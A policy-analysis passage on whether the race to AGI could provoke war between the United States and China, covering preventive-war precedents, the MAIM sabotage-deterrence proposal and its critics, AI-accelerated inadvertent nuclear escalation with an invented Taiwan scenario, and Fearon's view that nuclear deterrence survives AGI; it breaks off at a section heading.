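Historians have often seen preventive motives behind wars between great powers. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every such war between 1848 and 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In Fearon's own reading of 1914, fear of Russia's growing military power made German leaders more willing to run a serious risk of war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so he finds it hard to argue that preventive logic alone caused the war.

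Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison with AGI, since governments also expected them to transform the balance of power. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some American officers and public figures argued for attacking first. NSC 68, the policy paper that President Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because it would probably not work. According to the paper, atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make Moscow surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States built up its own forces instead. American intelligence had also misjudged the timing of the first Soviet bomb, which it thought most likely to come in 1953.

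Washington came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration studied military action, and in July 1963 it sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. State Department planners had argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance enough to justify the risks, and that a strike might only delay the programme. China tested its first bomb the following month. It used enriched uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, so they had misunderstood which plants mattered most.

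All the doubts about attacking AI also arose in these two cases. Officials did not think the shift would be decisive, misjudged when it would come and were unsure what to hit. China did not even have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. When states have bombed nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, the targets were much weaker countries without nuclear weapons.

People who expect AI to be decisive can reasonably reply that the United States was never about to lose the ability to defend itself, because after 1949, and still more after 1964, it kept forces that could devastate the Soviet Union or China. No nuclear-armed state has yet had good reason to think that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, so neither case shows how a state with that fear would behave. But an attack would be more dangerous now, because the United States and China both have nuclear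 weapons. A government that bombed the other's data centres to save its own deterrent would be attacking a country that could still destroy its cities.

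## The view that threats to sabotage AI projects can keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that governments could prevent a war by threatening to sabotage any rival's AI project that goes too far. Dan Hendrycks directs the research charity Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

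### How the threat is meant to work

On this view, a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that controls it may gain weapons that nobody else can resist, while an uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. A promise to use the technology peacefully would address only the first danger.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one might turn a few months' lead into an overwhelming lead.

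*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation, because they have both the motive and the means for sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible for several reasons. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would not need a new doctrine, since it is already their job to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

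*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by those who proposed MAIM, makes the weaker claim that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic. This is easier to defend. States may well be able to sabotage each other's AI projects, but a threat deters only those who know of it and believe it.

States would use the measures in MAIM roughly in order of severity. Spies first find out what a rival is building and where. Saboteurs then covertly interfere with a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that it fails or yields a poor system. If this does not stop the project, the attacker can escalate to physical attacks, up to missile strikes on data centres. The milder measures, and the prospect of the harsher ones, are meant to make strikes unnecessary.

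Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this to be stable without further effort. They want states to agree on a clear escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and enough transparency for a state to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. A government that followed this advice would deliberately leave some of its most valuable technology open to attack.

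### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as it does under MAD. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence, above all fully automated AI research |
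| Whether the other side can see the trigger | Usually, because satellites and radars detect missiles in flight | Partly, because large data centres are visible but new algorithms are not |
| Whether the threatened attack works | Almost certainly, if enough weapons survive to retaliate | Uncertain, because the project may have copies or move elsewhere |
| How long the effect lasts | Decades | Perhaps months or a few years |
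| What the victim does next | Fires any weapons it has left | Repairs the damage, protects the project better, retaliates or negotiates |

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines whether states could detect the progress that is supposed to trigger sabotage. He argues that chips and data centres, though the easiest things to count, are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington with R1, a model built at far lower cost than its American counterparts, partly through better algorithms. Arnold also describes a scenario in which American analysts overestimate China's progress. They see it stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and set off a round of sabotage and retaliation.

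Closer spying would reduce such mistakes, but a spy who can see how a rival's AI works may also be able to steal it. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts this theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. The theft would destroy nothing, but the victim might respond by locking down its laboratories, and the rival could then no longer see inside them.

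Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the comparison with MAD. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because sabotage stops a project without either. They also argue that MAIM would have to hold off a destabilising race for only some years, until states could move to a system that they can verify, whereas MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for decades. They compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and a state that sabotages an American or Chinese project has to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation.

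### Whether China would attack and the United States give way

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims. He assumes the United States is ahead, though the logic would also work with the roles reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall, or China would cease to be a great power.
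2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney assigns a 70 per cent probability to the claim about China's expectations. A takeoff that lasted months or years would give Beijing time to react to what its spies reported. But Beijing would also have to predict what an unprecedented technology could do, which is much harder than tracking its development. Beijing might reasonably conclude that its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

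Delaney puts the chance that China would then attack at 60 per cent. China would have little reason to trust American promises, given the commitment problem. He considers whether the United States could program its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any successor without the same safeguard, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a constraint. China might also hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to copy American systems. Cyberattacks are already a normal part of the rivalry, but missile strikes on another power's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

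Delaney also puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent. American voters care little about AI dominance, but they would care about avoiding nuclear war. China could make a settlement easier by limiting its own AI as well. If China sabotaged American projects while its own raced ahead, Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate. American leaders might also take the threat for a bluff, since China has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them.

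Multiplying the three probabilities gives Delaney about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows American AI in this way. By his figures, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. In the remaining 58 per cent, China does not mount an attack that causes a serious delay. These are one analyst's judgements, and there has been no comparable attack on a great power's AI to check them against. The probabilities also depend on each other, because China is more likely to attack if it thinks the United States will give way.

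### The RAND critics and the reply

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) set out the best-known case against MAIM in the month the proposal appeared. All three authors worked at RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later restated their objections and added an alternative.

They first question whether such threats are credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, as described above, data centres are exposed, security is poor and supply chains are fragile. They add that fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state in an AI race wants to spend on AI itself. The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. An attacker might interrupt one training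 run by disabling a single site, but it would have to hit far more to hold back an entire industry. A blockade on new chips would also leave a rival with the chips it has already installed.

The critics also see no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves is a usable threshold. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

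The power grid example helps their case, but a government knows when it is attacking a power grid. A laboratory that automates its research a little more each month may not know that it is approaching a red line, and its rival may not know either. This is why Delaney calls recursion a fuzzy threshold.

A state might also reach superintelligence before its rivals attack, and then be strong enough to stop them. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months or years, which would leave enough time for sabotage. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to attack before the recursion began, on much weaker evidence.

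Rehman and his co-authors make a simpler objection, that a state which halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, namely the programme. It might as well carry on and hope. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that finishing is worth V, that stopping is worth nothing, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q and costs the victim C on top of the lost project. Racing is then better than stopping if

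(1 − q)V > qC, or q < V/(V + C).

If V is 10 and C is 1, the state stops only if it thinks sabotage has at least a 91 per cent chance of success. Under nuclear deterrence, C might be 200, and a 5 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter the state. The risk of nuclear war can also strengthen MAIM. If successful sabotage brought a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 200, C would rise to 11 and the required chance of success would fall to 48 per cent. With these invented numbers, the threat of sabotage deters well only if sabotage nearly always works or might lead to nuclear war.

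Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. The threat could steer that state away from the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and make it spend money on protection. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn that its intentions were hostile. These aims are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance, and the response leaves open what the rivals would do once they knew the state was hostile.

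The most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia and is ready to fight over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence, even if no one had proposed MAIM. They add that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce the danger. They may be right, but states could adopt talks and inspections without preparing to attack each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop cheating.

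The critics also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance through AI is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand this. The distinction would be hard to apply in a crisis, because a government building AI to cure diseases and one building it to dominate the world might use the same kind of data centre, and both would regard an attack on it as unprovoked.

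### From a corrupted training run to a missile strike

An invented example shows how the measures might follow one another. It draws on Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks, which escalates from cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and the assassination of researchers up to conventional missiles and nuclear weapons.

Suppose an American company starts having its own AI models do its research. A Chinese spy reports this, and Beijing concludes that it has a few months to act. Beijing could raise the matter privately, and Washington could offer inspections, but Beijing says nothing because it does not want to expose its spy.

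Suppose Chinese hackers corrupt an American company's training run. The company gets a disappointing model, blames a programming error and starts again. The attack has delayed the project, but Washington does not know that China has set a limit on what it will tolerate. Beijing could stop here and use the delay to catch up. Or it could admit privately what it did and why, so that the Americans can respond to the warning.

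Some weeks later the company finds the malicious code, and American agencies are fairly confident that China is responsible. Washington moves the training to several heavily guarded sites, rather than offering talks or simply repairing the damage and treating the intrusion as espionage. American officials consider the move defensive, but Chinese officials see that they will soon be unable to sabotage the project easily.

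Criminals hired by Chinese agents then cut cables and damage power lines, and a fire kills two technicians. The two governments could still make a deal in which China ends the sabotage and freezes its own most advanced projects, and the United States suspends its automated research. But Americans now know about the attacks, and a president who suspends the research will appear to have given in to the attackers.

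If Beijing issued an ultimatum and then fired a missile at an American data centre in the desert, the conflict would pass from non-kinetic competition to limited armed attack, and China would clearly be the attacker. If it used an intercontinental missile of a type that normally carries a nuclear warhead, American officers would have at most about half an hour to work out what was on board. Beijing could reduce the danger by announcing the target and time in advance, but the company that runs the data centre could then move its staff and copies of its model to safety.

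The United States could choose not to retaliate, since few people have died and the model survives elsewhere. It could destroy one Chinese data centre, which would give both governments an obvious point to stop. Or it could attack the missile launchers and their command posts, which might make China fear for its nuclear forces. Either side could still propose a ceasefire, but the fighting would now be about much more than AI.

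Even the early steps might be less safe than they look. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. They think this could deter China from sabotage, in which case MAIM would fail and the American project would go ahead.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, considers more broadly how a state can discourage attacks on its AI. The state can make an attack less likely to succeed, make it more damaging to the attacker, or make peace more attractive. Deterrence theorists usually call these denial, punishment and positive inducements, including reassurance.

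Denial includes shooting down missiles, hiding facilities, strengthening them and keeping spares. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and security measures can slow its own AI work. The defender also has a lot to protect, and an attacker can target whatever remains weak. Poor odds may not deter an attacker if an attempt costs almost nothing, as with some cyberattacks. Mueller also counts destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them as denial, but warns that this could set off a major war.

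Punishment is cheaper, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. Mueller thinks that these probably discourage any attack large enough to cripple the other country's AI industry. Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI project may not work, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its project to destroy the leader's. The attacker may also doubt that anyone would carry out a harsher punishment. An attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear punishment, though Mueller notes that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

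Reassurance aims to make peace more acceptable to a potential attacker. Mueller notes that Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. The United States could offer reassurance by sharing technology, allowing inspections or, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, leaving its AI open to attack. Such offers work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves. Mueller expects reassurance to be more useful with other countries than between Washington and Beijing, at least for now.

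A government cannot fully pursue all three approaches, as Delaney's lists of policies show. Supporters of MAIM might stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and cyberattacks remain an alternative to missiles. Supporters of an American lead might harden data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. Mueller looks for measures that support one approach without undermining the others, such as better ways to identify attackers and forms of resilience that threaten nobody.

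### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 centres on resilience. The United States would give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, and to keeping its long-term options open. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Its inspiration comes from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. They would back this up with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and society-wide protections, from power grids to disaster recovery. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

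Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. He notes that Chinese experts do not appear to expect a decisive defeat. If he is right, states have time to adapt and little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI repeatedly improving AI could bring a sudden leap, and they fear that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic.

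If one country suddenly leaps ahead in AI, the effect of resilience depends on what a state protects. Strengthening the leading country's data centres would remove its rival's option of sabotage without reducing the rival's fear, and might tempt the rival to attack before the work was finished. Better protection for the rival's own nuclear forces and networks would reduce that fear, because the leader's new weapons could do less harm. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal includes some of both kinds of protection, since it also covers defences against AI-enabled weapons.

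## The view that AI-assisted fighting could turn nuclear by mistake

Two governments could go to war intending to use only conventional weapons and still end up using nuclear ones. This could happen if one attacks a radar or missile base for an ordinary military reason and the other mistakes this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In her testimony to a US congressional commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, Talmadge (2021) called the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms but growing. Her argument does not depend on AI. AI could make such a mistake more likely by speeding up the fighting, misreading the warning signs or giving each side better ways to deceive the other. It could also help leaders avoid the mistake.

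### Less time to judge

AI shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, China's main concept for a war with the United States relies on big data and AI to find weak points in American forces and help commanders decide quickly. The United States has similar aims. The head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

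If software on each side can pick out a missile launcher minutes after it leaves its shelter, the launcher's crew must fire or move within minutes. But officials may need hours to agree on the wording of a ceasefire offer, send it and get an answer, and by then the two forces may have exchanged several more rounds of strikes. A leader who sends an offer and sees the attacks continue may conclude that the enemy has rejected it.

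Having a person approve each strike does not restore the lost time. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were involved. Israeli operators reportedly had too little time to check the targets that a system called Lavender proposed.

Nuclear retaliation could speed up too. China long stored its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to Princeton Science and Global Security. Launching on warning would cut that delay to minutes. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites an estimate that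 leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate before the missile landed.

### Attacks on shared systems

Entanglement gives armed forces good reasons to attack things that the enemy also needs for nuclear war. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes satellites, radars and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, bases that hold both kinds of weapons, and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

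Talmadge lists the targets the United States would probably attack in a war over Taiwan. China's DF-26 missile can reach American forces on Guam, so the United States would want to destroy its launchers. But China can reportedly switch a DF-26 quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads, so losing any launcher would also weaken its nuclear forces. China uses the same coastal radio transmitters to send orders to its attack submarines and its nuclear-armed ones. Destroying the transmitters would help protect American ships, but it would also cut Beijing off from part of its nuclear deterrent. Attacks on air defences would open corridors for American aircraft to reach nuclear bases.

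Each of these attacks makes sense in a conventional war, and Chinese leaders might tolerate any one of them. Together, though, they would look much like the start of a campaign to disarm China. China would still have intercontinental missiles in its far west, but Talmadge thinks its leaders might fear losing those too.

American leaders could make a similar mistake. China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional missile defences, and Washington might think a nuclear strike was coming. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning". Even if Washington understood the attack correctly, it might worry that it would soon be unable to find China's mobile missiles, and so unable to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear. It would then have a reason to act while its sensors still worked.

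New conventional weapons could increase entanglement. *For Better or For Worse* (Acton 2019) gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders, which early-warning radars mostly cannot detect. Satellites built to warn of nuclear attack would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, it would therefore have a new reason to attack Russian and possibly Chinese early-warning satellites in a conventional war.

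Cyberattacks on command systems might come even earlier, during a crisis. According to NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, each side would be drawn to attacks it could reverse or limit to one region, because such attacks stay out of public view, bring a military advantage if the crisis gets worse, and show a willingness to take risks. But the victim would have to guess whether the attack was really limited.

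States could reduce these dangers by separating their nuclear and conventional systems. Acton and colleagues think China may not want to, partly because the risk of hitting nuclear forces helps deter American attacks on conventional ones. If so, keeping the systems entangled prevents some attacks but makes any that still happen more dangerous.

### False and poisoned information

AI can search satellite images and radar tracks for signs of an attack faster than people can. But Messmer notes that it is hard to understand how a neural network, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data, reaches its conclusions. Such a network also needs many examples to learn from, and there have been few nuclear crises. A model trained mostly on peacetime data might have had no examples of radar signals recorded while half the radars were under attack.

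An enemy can also falsify the data. The Modern War Institute essay describes fake imagery in satellite feeds, false inputs to automated detection systems, and deepfakes that imitate people in the nuclear chain of command. A fake launch order would have to get past codes and procedures, but a fake report that a base is under attack only has to convince a few people for several minutes. Officers who know about deepfakes may also distrust genuine messages, including an order to stop.

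Even a discovered intrusion into NC3 is hard to interpret. Acton and colleagues warn that a state could mistake code that only collects intelligence for a weapon meant to damage the system. In peacetime, technicians could study the code for weeks, but during a war, leaders might have to assume that software able to read their orders to missile crews could also block them.

The United States guards against sensor errors by requiring two different sources, usually satellites and radars, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks this safeguard. They infer this from published research because China's procedures are secret. Chinese researchers are trying to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Combining the data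 is faster and works better when one sensor fails, but it can hide which sensor detected what.

If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm one time in 1,000, independently of each other, both will be wrong at once only one time in a million. But if a single program combines their data and itself makes a false report one time in 1,000, adding more sensors will not remove that error.

### The false alarm of 1983

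In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted this because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. As Messmer recounts, he decided that it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov was reprimanded for not following protocol.

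An AI system might have helped if it had learned from enough images of sunlit clouds, but a new warning system has few past errors to learn from. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because of how he thought a government would start a nuclear war, which a program that only recognised missile launches would not have considered. If the program had reported 95 per cent confidence, Petrov might have been less willing to trust his own judgement. According to Richter and Tom, a Chinese expert cited this case and a 1980 false alarm in the army's newspaper in 2021 to argue against automating nuclear retaliation.

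Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack in peacetime with only five missiles made little sense. That reasoning would be less useful during a war. On the third day of a war over Taiwan, for example, an attack on air bases with five missiles might be plausible.

This difference can be put in numbers. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

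0.99a / (0.99a + f(1 − a)).

The values below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of attack (a) | Chance of false alarm (f) | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| War | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| War, with a more accurate system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| War, with damaged or deceived sensors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |

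An officer should disbelieve almost every alarm in peacetime, but the same alarm in war is probably genuine unless the fighting has made the warning system much less reliable. Leaders who did not know that their sensors were damaged or being fed false signals would be 91 per cent sure of an attack when they should be only 9 per cent sure.

### Fear of losing the weapons

A government that fears for its nuclear forces can protect them in ways that alarm its enemy. It can make mobile missiles harder to hit by moving them out of their bases, but Acton and colleagues warn that the enemy could mistake this for preparation to launch. They also suggest that if the United States attacked Russia's early-warning satellites, Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice. Moscow would not yet have decided to use nuclear weapons,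 but a false alarm from its radars might then be enough to start a nuclear war.

Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces can also authorise commanders to launch on their own. Cheng doubts that Xi Jinping would do this, because Xi has centralised power and has reason to worry about the armed forces' reliability. Central control makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but if only Beijing can order a launch, an enemy can prevent one by cutting communications, so Beijing may feel pressure to use its missiles while it still can. North Korea's solution, announced in 2022, is for its forces to launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangers its nuclear command system.

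A plan to launch on warning adds to the pressure. Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting one, which Chinese military writers call early warning counterstrike. China has built warning satellites and large radars, and American intelligence believes China is linking some of its newer missile silos to the system. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, agree that China has the necessary elements but say it does not appear to have made the change yet. Acton warns that if it does, American attacks on its warning systems could make Beijing fear that it must use its nuclear forces or lose them.

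China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A Chinese military textbook from 2013 treats launch on warning as compatible with this policy, as long as China has confirmed that the enemy has fired nuclear missiles. A false alarm would therefore be dangerous even if Chinese leaders intended to follow the policy.

Talmadge uses a crisis in 1969 to show how quickly leaders' fears can grow. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, Chinese leaders at first dismissed Moscow's nuclear threats, but they later became convinced three times that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. They once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its small nuclear force on alert but did not fire. Archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to carry out its threats, but it had tried to frighten China, so the crisis was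 only partly a misunderstanding.

### Nine hours in a war over Taiwan

The following scenario is invented, but it uses targets that Talmadge identifies and reactions that Acton and colleagues consider possible. It begins on the third day of a conventional war, after Chinese missiles have hit American ships and an air base on Guam. Both governments still intend to avoid using nuclear weapons.

| Hour | What happens | What the systems report | What leaders infer |
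|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | American missiles destroy DF-26 launchers that were firing at ships | American software counts fewer conventional launchers; Chinese software counts fewer nuclear-capable ones | Washington thinks its ships are safer; Beijing thinks the Americans are willing to hit nuclear forces |
| 2 | The United States destroys coastal transmitters to isolate Chinese attack submarines | Beijing has lost contact with its nuclear-armed submarines too | Beijing suspects that the Americans want to disarm China |
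| 3 | Chinese technicians find American spying software in a military network | Chinese software rates a campaign against China's nuclear forces as the likeliest explanation of the day's events | Beijing thinks its intercontinental missiles may be next |
| 4 | China moves mobile intercontinental missiles out of their bases and puts missiles in silos on alert | American software reports probable preparations for a launch | Washington thinks China may be about to use nuclear weapons |
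| 6 | China disables an American early-warning satellite to help its conventional missiles reach Guam | American commanders lose part of their view of Chinese launches | Washington suspects that China is trying to hide a nuclear launch |
| 7 | The United States fires conventional missiles at anti-satellite weapons deep inside China | Chinese sensors detect missiles heading towards an area near the silos | Beijing thinks the attack on its intercontinental missiles has begun |
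| 9 | China fires a nuclear missile at an American air base | Both sides detect a nuclear explosion | Washington has to decide whether this is a warning or the start of a larger attack |

The war crosses the nuclear threshold because Beijing wrongly believes that Washington is trying to destroy China's nuclear forces. Most sensor reports are accurate, but the software misjudges the enemy's intentions, first in China at hour 3 and then in the United States at hour 4. Human analysts could have made the same mistakes. AI makes the situation worse by producing these judgements quickly and helping both sides fit so many attacks into nine hours.

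Talmadge suggests that China might strike an air base because the aircraft there threatened its arsenal, or explode a nuclear weapon over an empty area as a signal. She says this is her own deduction, and that Chinese experts often deny that China would use nuclear weapons this way. China's leaders might also use nuclear weapons deliberately because they were losing. According to Defense Priorities, a failed invasion of Taiwan could be a matter of life and death for them. American leaders might not be able to tell which motive led to the strike.

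Either side could have stopped the escalation. Washington could have left the transmitters alone and accepted more danger to its ships. Beijing could have waited, because most of its intercontinental missiles had survived. If nuclear war requires four false inferences, each with an independent one-in-two chance, its probability is about 6 per cent. In practice, one false inference would make the next more likely, because leaders who already suspect an attack tend to see new evidence as confirmation.

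### Whether better sensing would prevent mistakes

Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, judges that there is an "extremely low" risk of a major conventional war between China and the United States inadvertently turning nuclear. He examines the pressure to use weapons before losing them, unauthorised or accidental launches, and attempts to limit damage, taking into account how well China's nuclear forces and NC3 could survive. But he says that both sides must take precautions and show restraint to keep the risk low, and in the scenario above they do neither.

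Chinese thinking about nuclear war is another reason for restraint. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) found from Chinese texts and interviews that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control escalation after the first nuclear use, so leaders would hesitate to use even a few weapons. However, Acton and colleagues note that people in China and Russia generally do not consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk, and argue that this belief makes such escalation more likely because leaders take fewer precautions in peacetime and more readily assume the worst in a war.

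AI could reduce the danger by filtering out false alarms and detecting real attacks sooner. Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts expect it to do both and to give leaders more time to decide. That would require the system to work as well in war as in tests, and enough of its sensors to survive. Governments would also have to use any extra time for deliberation. If AI saved three minutes but the armed forces then adopted a plan that relied on launching three minutes sooner, leaders would have no more time to decide than before.

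AI would also have to help leaders understand the enemy's intentions. At hour 2 in the scenario, perfect sensors would show Beijing which transmitters the Americans had destroyed, but not why. A good analysis program could point out that the transmitters also served attack submarines and that the Americans had not touched China's intercontinental missiles. This might be enough to prevent the mistake. But an enemy that wanted to disarm China might try to make its first attacks look like part of a conventional war, so a reliable program might have to report that the enemy's intention was unclear.

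Both sides would need such a program, because good American analysis would not correct a Chinese mistake. Better American sensors might even make Beijing more afraid, since they could help find Chinese missiles. The Modern War Institute essay raises the possibility that uncertainty would instead discourage a first strike. An attacker that cannot tell real missiles from decoys has less reason to think it can destroy all the real ones. But the same decoys and false signals could cause false alarms, so they might make a mistaken attack more likely even if they deter a planned one.

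## The view that nuclear deterrence survives AI

If no AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, governments would have much less reason to attack a rival's AI programme. James Fearon argues this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He expects AGI to change economies and armies, but not to free any state from the danger that a nuclear-armed enemy will destroy its cities. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on when a particular kind of AI arrives.

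### Why a stronger state could not safely invade

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could threaten the whole population. Fearon draws on Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons removed this step. A nuclear-armed country that has lost on the battlefield can still destroy the victor's cities, so the victor cannot safely march on the loser's capital.

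Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses North Korea as his main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and in earlier times a determined great power could have overrun it unless another great power protected it. Nuclear weapons now make its government quite secure against invasion. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but can force little on it. AGI might make that advantage ten thousandfold, but North Korea would still have its missiles. However, North Korea also has conventional weapons within range of Seoul, and nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006, so nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation for its security.

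Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more. AGI could still help a state take territory that its enemy does not consider vital.

### Why Fearon doubts a disarming strike or a perfect defence

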